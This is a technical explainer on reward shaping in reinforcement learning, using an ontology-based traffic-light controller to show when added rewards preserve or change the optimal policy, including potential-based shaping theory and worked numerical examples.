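# Adding ontology-derived terms to a reward function, and how added rewards change what an agent learns

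## What are reward augmentation and ontologies?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. In reward augmentation, the designer adds a term to the score that is computed from an ontology, a formal, machine-readable description of the concepts in a domain and how they relate. *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (Ghanadbashi, 2024) names the technique and makes it one part of a larger system, the ontology-enhanced decision-making model (OntoDeM). One of its test cases, a program that controls the traffic lights at a road junction, will serve as the running example.

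### The agent and its reward

At each step the traffic-light controller receives a *state*, a description of the junction at that moment. In Ghanadbashi's version, the state consists of the colour of the light and how long it has shown, the queue and density of vehicles in each lane, and the type, position and waiting time of the vehicles. The controller then takes one of two *actions*: Keep the current phase of the lights, or Switch. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

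After each action, the controller receives a number called the reward. Ghanadbashi calculates it by adding up the waiting times of all vehicles before the action and subtracting the total one step later. (A vehicle counts as waiting when it moves at less than 0.1 metres per second.) The reward is negative if total waiting has grown and positive if it has fallen, for example because a green light has released a queue. This is the *base reward*, which defines the task before anyone adds other rewards. The reward is different from the goal, which is the outcome the designer wants, here less waiting. The controller learns only from the reward, which is feedback on how well it is meeting that goal.

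Grabbing the largest reward at the next step would make for a poor controller. Switching costs a yellow phase, two seconds long in one of Ghanadbashi's simulations, so waiting may get worse before it gets better. Reinforcement learning therefore ranks policies by their *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the interaction never ends, and gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. An agent with γ = 0.95 in effect looks about 20 steps ahead, which is roughly 100 seconds for a controller that decides every five seconds.

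Some invented numbers show what this does. Say total waiting now stands at 100 seconds, and follow it for three steps after each choice.

| First action | Total waiting after each step | Rewards | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 90, 120, 150 | +10, −30, −30 | −41.3 | +10 |
| Switch | 115, 70, 60 | −15, +45, +10 | +33.6 | −15 |

A controller that looks ahead switches. A controller with γ = 0 counts only the first reward, and leaves the queue standing.

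Real traffic is random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different returns, and the theory therefore uses the expected, or average, return. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. The *Q-value* gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. If the futures in the table were certain and ended after three steps, the Q-values for γ = 0.9 would be −41.3 for Keep and 33.6 for Switch. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return. In every state, it picks an action with the highest Q-value, assuming all later actions are also optimal.

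Nobody hands the controller these Q-values. In Q-learning, a standard method that Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, set out in their survey, the agent starts from guesses and corrects one of them after each action:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

The action a has led from state s to state s′, and a′ ranges over the actions available in s′. The bracket holds the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. At first, a reward therefore changes only the Q-value of the action right before it. Earlier actions get credit on later visits, as the better estimate spreads back one step at a time. This process is slow, which is one of the main reasons for adding reward.

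### What an ontology holds

Ghanadbashi takes over a definition from Feilmayr and Wöß, for whom an ontology is "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". In practice it is a file that engineers write, with help from experts in the domain, in a language such as OWL (the Web Ontology Language). A few lines of the traffic ontology, put into plain words, look like this:

| Part | Example |
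|---|---|
| Concepts | Vehicle, Lane, Road, Traffic signal; an emergency vehicle is a kind of vehicle |
| Properties | A vehicle has a type, a length and a position (Moving or Stationary) |
| Relations | A vehicle is on a lane; a road consists of lanes; a traffic signal regulates a road |
| Instances | Traffic signal A, at one particular junction, whose phase is now Red |
| Rules | If a vehicle is stationary on a lane under a signal's control, its waiting time equals the time elapsed in the signal's current phase |

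The concepts in an ontology form a hierarchy, and each concept inherits the properties of those above it. An engineer who has stated that vehicles have positions does not have to repeat this for ambulances.

The rules let the file yield facts that nobody entered. A program called an inference engine compares the "if" part of each rule with the known facts and, where they match, adds the "then" part to those facts. In an invented example for the last rule in the table, vehicle 12 is stationary in a lane, the lane belongs to a road under signal A, and signal A has been in its present phase for 40 seconds. No sensor has reported how long vehicle 12 has waited. These facts match the rule, so the engine records a wait of 40 seconds, which gives the controller a complete state to act on.

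Ghanadbashi used this rule in a test where the controller could not observe the waiting times of half the vehicles. The rule gives a sensible guess, but the guess is right only if the vehicle stopped just as the phase began. The engine must also already have data showing that the vehicle is present and stationary. A car that stopped ten seconds ago is still assigned a wait of 40 seconds, because the engine applies the rule correctly but the rule is only approximate.

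Filling in a waiting time improves the state but doesn't change the reward formula. OntoDeM uses the ontology in several ways that leave the formula unchanged, including ruling out impossible or unsafe actions. For reward augmentation, it also needs *importance weights*, numbers that engineers attach to the ontology's entries to mark how much each matters. For example, they can give an emergency vehicle the highest weight and an ordinary car a low one.

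In writing about AI, "ontology" can also mean the categories in which an agent itself represents the world. An agent of the kind Murphy describes keeps an internal state, updates it with every observation, and may also learn a *world model*, which predicts what will follow from an action. In a neural network, this model is stored in the learned parameters, usually in a form that people cannot read directly. An ontology in Ghanadbashi's sense is an engineered knowledge base outside those parameters, which someone can open and correct. A controller may have both, and they may not agree.

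### Why designers add reward

In many practical tasks, an agent learns poorly from the available reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists the common problems: the reward may be rare, arrive long after the actions that earned it, cover a whole sequence of decisions at once, or only approximate what the designer wants.

A model can learn very little from a reward it rarely receives. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a video-generating model on puzzles with a reward of 1 for a full solution and 0 for anything else. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, 1,000 training steps raised the success rate to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle about joining coloured dots, the rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle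 and reinforces the better ones. When every attempt fails, they all score 0, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for getting parts of the structure right, which gives the model something to learn from before it can solve whole puzzles.

Robotics has the same difficulty. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), many recent projects train robots on success or failure alone, while others write denser rewards by hand or learn them from demonstrations. The traffic controller has less of this difficulty because it gets a reward at every step. Its problem is more one of delay, because the benefit of switching appears only after the yellow phase has made traffic worse.

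Designers also add reward because the base reward leaves something out. A sum of waiting times counts a second of an ambulance's time the same as a second of anyone else's. It also has no term for exhaust, which *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) addresses. Yu and colleagues point out that balancing several objectives and constraints in one hand-made function is hard, and they see promise in generating rewards from formal descriptions of the task instead. This is much of the appeal of an ontology. If engineers have already written down that ambulances matter more than cars, it seems wasteful not to use that information when training the agent.

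Whatever the motive, the general form is the same:

r′ = r + f

The agent trains on the *shaped reward* r′, which is the sum of the base reward r and the *added reward* f. The added reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Murphy writes it as F and Ghanadbashi as φ. In OntoDeM it is an "efficiency rate", which compares the weighted change an action causes with the weighted values observed before the action.

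Adding reward to guide learning is usually called *reward shaping*. Bahrpeyma uses the term only for this additive form, not for methods that discard r and train on a substitute. Because addition keeps r, a designer can train the controller on r′ and then use r alone to measure how much waiting it causes.

### Teaching a task faster, or changing it

An added reward can serve either of two purposes, and an f that suits one may ruin the other.

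Sometimes the base reward r is correct but hard to learn from, and the designer adds f to help the agent find the best policy sooner. The best policy under r′ should then also be the best policy under r, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Murphy notes that adding reward can in general change the optimal policy, and in bad cases the agent learns to collect f and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that the optimal policy stays the same if f is built from differences in a "potential" assigned to each state.

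In other cases the base reward itself is the problem. For example, an ambulance may be waiting alone on one road while six cars wait on the other. Since the base reward counts only seconds of waiting, the best policy under it may well be to release the cars first. A designer who adds a reward for releasing the ambulance wants the best policy to change, so the addition has failed if that policy stays the same.

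Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under the base reward the Q-value of releasing the cars is 30 and that of releasing the ambulance is 20. If an added reward raises the ambulance's Q-value by 5, releasing the cars still has the higher value, 30 to 25. If it raises it by 15, releasing the ambulance has the higher value, 35 to 30. The larger addition is a bug if the designer wanted the agent to learn the waiting-time task faster, but a designer who wanted ambulances to go first would find the smaller one useless because it doesn't change which action ranks higher.

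The size of f therefore determines how much the ambulance's time counts relative to everyone else's, whether or not the designer considered this. One alternative is multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps the objectives separate. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) describes the reward in this approach as a list of numbers, one per objective. Someone still has to decide how many car-seconds an ambulance-second is worth, but the decision is explicit.

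The way to measure success also depends on the purpose of the added term f. If f is meant to help the agent learn the original task, the test is performance on the original reward r, which is how Bahrpeyma describes the practice in reward shaping. If f is meant to change the task, r is the wrong measure. A controller that holds up six cars to let an ambulance through can score worse on total waiting time while doing exactly what the designer wanted, so evaluators have to measure the ambulance's waiting time separately.

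Ghanadbashi's thesis introduces reward augmentation as a kind of reward shaping, meant to give the agent more frequent feedback on appropriate behaviour. In the traffic study, however, it is meant to favour the road with the most important vehicles, which changes the task. If the six cars at a junction should go first under r but the ambulance should go first under the engineers' weights, no f can both guide the agent towards the behaviour r rewards and favour the ambulance's road.

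## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A designer who adds f only to speed up learning usually can't check whether f changes the best policy, because the best policy under r is still unknown. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that gives a rule about f alone, which the designer can apply before training and for any task.

### The theorem and its conditions

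The theorem concerns a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. The model consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the discount factor γ, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action.

The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is, and sets

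f(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An added reward of this form is called *potential-based*. Roughly, the agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a less promising one.

The theorem shows that if f is potential-based, r + f and r have the same optimal policies, so this form is sufficient. It is also necessary in the sense that any f without this form changes the optimal policy for some environment and base reward.

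For the guarantee to hold, Φ must depend only on the state. The γ in f must also be the γ that the agent uses in its updates, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. If γ = 1, distant rewards count in full, and the task also needs an end state that the agent is certain to reach under any policy. In that state, the agent must earn no further reward and Φ must be 0.

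Φ does not have to be accurate. If a designer rates the worst states as the most promising, the agent will probably learn more slowly, but the optimal policy stays the same.

### Why the added reward cancels out

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Discounted in the usual way, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

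Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If γ is below 1 and the process never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and takes the last term with it. What remains is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

where G is the return under r and G′ the return under r + f. The route the agent took has dropped out.

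Since this holds for every possible sequence of states, it also holds for the average over sequences. So for any policy, the Q-value of taking action a in state s becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted is the same for every action. In a state with a potential of 12, Q-values of 30 for releasing the cars and 20 for releasing the ambulance become 18 and 8. The agent still releases the cars first, because that action's Q-value is still higher by 10.

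Ng, Harada and Russell reached the same equation by another route, which does not follow the agent through time. The optimal Q-values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, in which E stands for the average over possible next states:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the bracket and take it away again within the maximum, where it is the same for every a′:

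Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the bracket sum to r + f, so the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task.

The junction example from the first section shows the cancellation in numbers. Let Φ be minus the total waiting time. The starting state has 100 seconds of waiting, so its potential is −100. The example stops after three steps, so the final state gets a potential of 0.

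| First action | Base rewards | Added rewards | Return under r | Return under r + f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +10, −30, −30 | +19, −18, +120 | −41.3 | 58.7 |
| Switch | −15, +45, +10 | −3.5, +52, +70 | 33.6 | 133.6 |

The two streams of added reward look very different, but each adds up to exactly 100 after discounting. The final potential must be 0 because otherwise the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) would remain and would differ between the two rows. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) includes the same restriction for tasks of finite length.

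Potentials that grow without limit can also break the cancellation. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the example of two endless roads leading away from a starting point. On such roads a designer can write any reward as a difference of potentials, even a bonus of 1 for each step along the right-hand road. But Φ then has to grow so fast that γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not shrink to zero, and the agent turns right to collect the bonus. This cannot happen if the set of states is finite or the potential is bounded, as it is when based on the length of queues in lanes that hold a limited number of cars.

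### All policies keep their rank

The proof also shows that adding f preserves the ranking of all policies and the differences between their expected returns. From a fixed start state s₀, f changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, −Φ(s₀). If the start state is random, the constant is the average of −Φ over the possible start states, which is the same for every policy because a policy doesn't affect where it starts. A policy whose expected return is 2 below the best under r is therefore also 2 below the best under r + f.

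Learning algorithms often don't reach the best policy. If an added reward f preserved only which policies are optimal, a policy that is nearly optimal under r + f might be poor under r. For this reason, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the entire ranking of policies.

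*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the converse also holds. If, for each state s, an added reward f shifts the return of every route from s by the same amount, then f must be potential-based. Let K(s) be the total that f adds to the return along any endless route from s. After one step to s′, the rest of the route adds γK(s′), so K(s) = f(s, a, s′) + γK(s′). Therefore f(s, a, s′) = K(s) − γK(s′), which is the potential form with Φ = −K.

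Jenner and colleagues compare this to gravity. The energy needed to carry a load up a hill depends on the heights of the bottom and the top, not on the path. Physicists call such a force conservative, and the word "potential" comes from physics.

### A bonus that traps the agent

An invented example shows what goes wrong without the potential form. An agent with γ = 0.9 starts in state A. A goal worth 10 is ten steps away, and the route to it does not pass through B, a state next to A. The designer believes B is useful to pass through and adds a reward of +1 each time the agent enters it.

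The goal reward arrives on the tenth step, so from the start it is worth 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.87. Stepping into B and back again takes two steps, and an agent that does this for ever collects

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The loop pays more than the goal, so the optimal policy is now to go round in it and never arrive.

Suppose the designer expresses the same belief as a potential, with Φ(B) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Entering B now adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward. Leaving B subtracts 1, which is discounted to 0.9 because it happens one step later. The total added over a full loop is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

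| Policy | Return under r | With +1 for entering B | With Φ(B) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Visit B once, then go to the goal | 3.14 | 4.14 | 3.14 |
| Enter B and stay there | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loop in and out of B for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

In the last column, even staying in B earns nothing. The agent receives 0.9 on entering B and then loses 0.1 at every step, because γΦ(B) − Φ(B) = −0.1, and those losses add up to 0.9. All four totals match the base returns because A, where the agent starts, has a potential of 0.

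The factor γ is easy to leave out, but without it the agent can again gain by looping. If f is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(B) = 10, the agent gains 10 on entering B and loses 10 on leaving, but the loss comes a step later and is discounted to 9. Each loop therefore has a net gain of 1, and looping for ever is again worth 5.26. With γ included, the agent gains only 9 on entering B, and the discounted loss cancels it.

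Jenner and colleagues derive a check that can expose such cases without training. A potential-based f must give the same discounted total on any two two-step routes with the same start and end. If the agent in the example can also wait at A, the entry bonus gives 1 for A–B–A and 0 for waiting two steps, so it fails the check. Where any two moves out of a state can be followed by moves to a common state, an f that passes the check for every such pair of routes must be potential-based.

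### What "necessary" means here

Some other kinds of added reward also leave the best policy unchanged. In the example, an entry bonus of 0.5 does so because looping is then worth 2.63 and the goal 3.87. The break-even bonus is about 0.74. Even the original bonus of 1 leaves the best policy unchanged if the goal is closer. At seven steps the goal is worth 5.31, slightly more than the loop, but at eight steps it is worth 4.78, and the best policy is to keep looping.

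Whether a bonus that isn't potential-based changes the best policy depends on its size, the layout of the environment and the base reward. The necessity result means that a designer who knows none of these can't rule out a change. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell say that added rewards that aren't potential-based may lead to worse policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task.

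To see why a bad case must exist, consider an environment where each action leads to one certain next state and f is the only reward. Suppose all actions in each state s have the same optimal Q-value, V(s). Then V(s) = f(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) for every possible move, so f is potential-based with Φ = −V. Therefore, if f is not potential-based, in some state s an action a must have a higher optimal Q-value than another action b, by some amount δ.

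We can choose a base reward r that gives a small positive reward ε whenever the agent takes b in s, and zero otherwise. Under r, b is the only optimal action in s. The total discounted reward from r is at most ε / (1 − γ). If ε is small enough that this bound is below δ, then a has a higher return than b in s under r + f, so f has changed the optimal policy.

This argument works inside a single known environment, and only the base reward had to be chosen to suit it, so knowing the environment helps less than one might expect. The 1999 result assumed that any state might lead to any other, but most designers know more than that. Someone who trains an agent on a grid knows that it can't jump across the map, even if they don't know exactly where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that potentials remain the only safe additions in such cases too. Their result assumes that whenever a state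 can lead to two different next states, the agent can choose between them by taking different actions in at least one environment consistent with what the designer knows.

### Choosing the potential

Any bounded Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer can choose Φ solely to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating the optimal value function, which is the value function of the best policy. Zou, Ren and colleagues showed in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) that if Φ equals the optimal value function exactly, the expected shaped reward of an action is its optimal Q-value minus the highest optimal Q-value in that state. The best action therefore has an expected immediate reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. With Q-values of 30 for the cars and 20 for the ambulance, the shaped rewards would be 0 and −10, so a controller that used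 only the immediate reward would choose correctly.

A designer who knew the optimal value function would have little need to train an agent, so the practical question is how good an estimate has to be. In experiments by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), an agent had to cross a grid from one corner to the other, with a penalty of 1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the estimate on how many flags it already had. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), an approximate value function of this kind helped the agent learn more quickly how to reach the series of goals.

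### Potentials for actions

A potential over states can express "this is a good position" but not "this is a good move". For advice about moves, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well:

f = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action that the agent takes in the next state. This already departs from the usual setting, where the reward for a step depends on the state, the action and the next state only. The sum telescopes as before, but it leaves a different remainder:

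Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

The remainder now varies with the action, so the action with the highest Q′ may not be the best one. Forbes and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only if the agent adds the potential back and picks the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

In the junction example, the base Q-values are 20 for releasing the ambulance and 30 for releasing the cars. Suppose an engineer advises releasing the ambulance and gives that action a potential of 15 and releasing the cars a potential of 0. After training on the shaped reward, the controller's Q-values are 5 and 30, so without the correction, the advice has made releasing the ambulance look worse than before. Adding the potentials back gives 20 and 30, the same values as under r.

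The same correction explains why the advice influences what the controller tries early on but not what it settles on. If all the learned values start at 0, the controller at first compares only the potentials, 15 against 0, and releases the ambulance. As it gains experience, the learned values come to outweigh the difference in potentials, and it ends up releasing the cars.

### Potentials that change over time

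Designers sometimes revise a potential during training, for example when a program estimates it from the agent's experience. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if f takes the form

f = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the moment at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the moment at which it arrived in s′. The potential of each state has to be the one in force on arrival. If a state had a potential of 4 when the agent entered and 6 by the time it left, the charge for leaving must still be 4. The sum then telescopes to −Φ(s₀, t₀). A program that looks up the current value and charges 6 would leave an unmatched 2 behind.

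This result contradicted the common intuition that an agent can't settle on a policy until its reward stops changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never stop changing. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and +100 at the goal. One version of the agent received a random potential between 0 and 50 for each state it entered. Another received a random potential between 0 and its current distance from the goal, which on average rewarded it for moving away. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, both versions learned the 41-step route, as did an agent without shaping. The two shaped versions took longer, as expected, because their potentials were uninformative or misleading.

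Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping with a fixed potential Φ is equivalent to starting the agent's Q-values at Φ(s) instead of 0, provided that the agent chooses actions by comparing Q-values and not by their absolute size. Devlin and Kudenko proved that no choice of initial Q-values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because the later changes are not available when learning begins. A designer can therefore use a changing potential to keep steering the agent's exploration throughout training.

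The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn at once, as when each junction in a town has its own controller. Potential-based shaping then preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no single agent could do better by changing its own, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents could take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, for +10 if they chose the same action and −10 if they didn't. Without shaping, pairs of agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. With random, ever-changing potentials they did so more often, because they explored differently and reached a different equilibrium. They never settled on the mismatch, which isn't an equilibrium.

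Forbes and colleagues credit Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) with showing that the potential can also depend on the agent's *belief state*, its estimate of how likely each possible situation is. This matters for agents with incomplete information, such as a controller that can't observe the waiting times of half the vehicles. Other researchers have combined potentials over actions and over time to convert arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones, with mixed success.

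### The wider family of harmless changes

The necessity proof used a base reward chosen so that adding f would change the best policy. A designer usually has one particular base reward in mind, and often one particular environment. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged when both are fixed, and found a much larger family. Their result applies to adding f, since f is the difference between the new reward and the old.

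| Change to the reward | Keeps the optimal policies? | Keeps the whole ranking? | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Yes | Yes | The agent's γ |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Yes | Yes | The base reward |
| Move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, keeping its average | Yes | Yes | The probabilities of the outcomes |
| Any change after which the same actions are best in every state | Yes | Not always | The probabilities and the actions that are already best |
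| Change the sizes of rewards but keep their order, with zero staying at zero | Not always | Not always | – |

Adding half the base reward, f = 0.5r, gives 1.5r and leaves the best policy unchanged, even though f is usually not potential-based. This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, because f was chosen to fit one base reward. If the designer kept this f but changed the base reward, the sum could favour different actions.

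A designer can move reward between an action's possible outcomes only when chance affects which one occurs. Suppose Switch is equally likely to clear a queue or leave it blocked, and earns 10 either way. Giving 20 for a cleared queue and 0 for a blocked one keeps the average at 10, so no policy gains or loses. At another junction, where Switch clears the queue 80% of the time, the new scheme gives 16 on average, while the old one still gives 10. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards that are interchangeable in one environment can differ almost without restriction in another, wherever the probabilities differ. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its added terms cancel whatever the probabilities are. A designer who trains a controller in simulation and expects to retrain it on real traffic therefore has good reason to prefer potential-based shaping.

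*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates the result that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of potentials, multiplication and moving reward between outcomes turns one into the other.

A designer who cares only about the optimal policies has more freedom. Skalse and colleagues define the largest harmless class as follows. A new reward r₂ has the same optimal policies as r if there is a function Ψ over states such that

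E[r₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under r. Ψ then serves as the optimal value function for the new reward, and the condition amounts to requiring that the best actions stay the best and that no others join them. The bonus that raised the ambulance's Q-value from 20 to 25, while the cars stayed at 30, satisfies it for that choice. To know this in advance, however, the designer would have had to know the two Q-values, or at least have a bound on the gap between them. The class is thus more useful for judging an added reward after the fact than for designing one.

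Rewards built from rankings of importance can lead to different optimal policies even when the ranking stays the same, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose one route gives rewards of 2 and then 2 again, and another gives 3 and then 0. With γ = 0.9, the first route is better, at 3.8 to 3. Raising the 3 to 5 keeps all the rewards in the same order, but makes the second route better, at 5 to 3.8. Engineers who agree that an ambulance matters more than a bus, and a bus more than a car, can therefore still get different optimal policies depending on the numbers they assign.

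## Does an ontology-derived reward meet that condition?

OntoDeM derives three kinds of reward from its ontology, and none of them has the potential form. The main one is the efficiency rate, which Ghanadbashi adds to the base reward. The other two are a reward for keeping the state similar and a set of rewards built from "belief labels". The thesis cites earlier work on reward shaping but does not prove that adding the efficiency rate leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The analysis below is original, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

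Without the guarantee, the designer has to work out what each term does in a particular task.

### What the efficiency rate measures

The efficiency rate of an action is

e = weighted sum of the values that changed / weighted sum of the values observed beforehand

Each value, such as the number of vehicles waiting in a lane, counts in proportion to its importance weight. Ghanadbashi's formal definition of the numerator uses the values after the action, but a traffic example in the thesis uses the reduction in waiting vehicles. The thesis also does not specify whether a growing queue counts as a negative change, a positive change or no change.

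For tasks without discounting, a quick check is whether the added rewards around every loop of states sum to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). In the table below, all weights are 1, and a queue shrinks from ten vehicles to five and then grows back to ten.

| What counts as the change | 10 → 5 | 5 → 10 | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction, negative if the queue grows | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
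| Reductions only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Size of the change, in either direction | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Value after the action | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The reward fails the check under every reading. If only reductions count, the controller collects another 0.5 each time the queue halves, and it can repeat this forever because new vehicles keep arriving. If the size of the change counts, the controller earns more when the queue grows back than when it clears. If the value after the action counts, the controller earns most by letting queues grow, which can't be what Ghanadbashi intended.

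The first reading fits the traffic example best, and under it the controller loses reward over the loop. Without discounting, this holds for any queue that changes and returns to its starting length without emptying. The term still distorts the reward, because queues at traffic lights rise and fall in every cycle, and a controller loses reward for large swings even if they cause no extra waiting.

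The formula also divides by zero when the queue is empty. A programmer might set e to 0 in that case. Clearing ten vehicles then earns a reward of 1 and the refill from zero brings no penalty, so the loop again yields a net reward, even under the first reading.

### Why slow clearing earns more

Suppose the queue only ever shrinks, so that loops don't matter. The total still depends on how it shrinks. Clearing ten vehicles at once earns 10/10 = 1. Clearing them one by one earns

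1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/1 = 2.93

The queue shrinks with each departure, so each vehicle counts as a larger share of it, and the last one alone earns as much reward as clearing all ten at once. Discounting narrows the gap because most of the reward in the slow version comes late, but the slow version still earns 2.11 with γ = 0.95 and 1.53 with γ = 0.9. Clearing the queue at once earns more only if γ is below about 0.83.

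*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a related problem with rewards that a language model generates, where bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer routes or a delayed ending. A bonus that the agent can collect only once does not accumulate, but it can still change which route is best.

Whether a traffic controller would clear queues slowly depends on the scale of the base reward, which penalises every second of waiting. Ten stationary cars reduce the reward by 50 in a single five-second step, while clearing the queue slowly adds less than 2 in total through the efficiency rate, e. At that scale, e could change only close decisions. If a programmer rescaled the base reward to lie between 0 and 1, as is common in reinforcement learning, the gain from slow clearing could outweigh the penalty for delay.

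### A potential with the same preference

The ontology's weights can also go into a potential. Let Q be the weighted queue, the sum of the weights of all waiting vehicles, and set

Φ(s) = −ln(1 + Q)

The logarithm is a natural choice because removing a small fraction of a long queue lowers ln Q by about that fraction, and the efficiency rate measures the same fraction. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when the queue is empty and gives that state a potential of 0.

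Without discounting, the added reward for a step from Q to Q′ is ln((1 + Q) / (1 + Q′)). Clearing ten vehicles at once now earns ln 11 = 2.40. Clearing them one by one earns

ln(11/10) + ln(10/9) + … + ln(2/1) = ln 11 = 2.40

The total no longer depends on the path. With discounting, each reward changes, but both totals are still 2.40. In the loop from ten vehicles to five and back, the controller gains 0.61 and then loses it.

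*The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) describes a reward of this kind, built from a knowledge graph (a network of facts similar to an ontology), for agents that have to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The potential is half the sum of 1 for carrying the key, 2 for having an open door in view and 1 for having the goal in view. Each part counts only if the graph contains the matching fact, such as that a key opens a door. In one of these puzzles, 29 of 30 agents trained with the shaped reward reached the goal, compared with 21 of 30 without it.

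To keep the guarantee, a traffic engineer would have to handle three details:

- **The end of a simulation.** One of Ghanadbashi's simulations stops after 1,000 seconds, when vehicles may still be waiting. The program has to set the final potential to 0 anyway, as Syed does.
- **Changing weights.** OntoDeM can raise a weight during operation, for example when an emergency vehicle arrives. As with any changing potential, the program must keep using the value on arrival. If ten cars double in weight while they wait, their potential falls from −2.40 to −3.04, and using the new value would leave 0.65 that never cancels.
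- **Hidden vehicles.** If the controller can't observe every vehicle, the program has to calculate Q from a partial observation. Syed warns that this could in principle alter the optimal policy. The added rewards still cancel along every route, because the cancellation needs only one fixed number per step. However, an agent that treats a partial observation as the full state is outside the theorem's setting, with or without shaping.

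### How large must an ambulance's weight be?

An efficiency rate that isn't policy-preserving may still leave the controller's choice unchanged. Suppose the controller can release one of two roads. One ambulance with weight w waits on road A, and twelve cars, each with weight 1, wait on road B. The efficiency rate is w / (w + 12) for releasing A and 12 / (w + 12) for releasing B, so releasing A has the higher rate when w exceeds 12.

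But the controller compares r + e, so the outcome also depends on the units of r. The table shows the shaped reward for two possible base rewards, the share of the thirteen vehicles released and the number released.

| Weight w | Share: release A | Share: release B | Number: release A | Number: release B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 12.55 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.89 | 12.11 |
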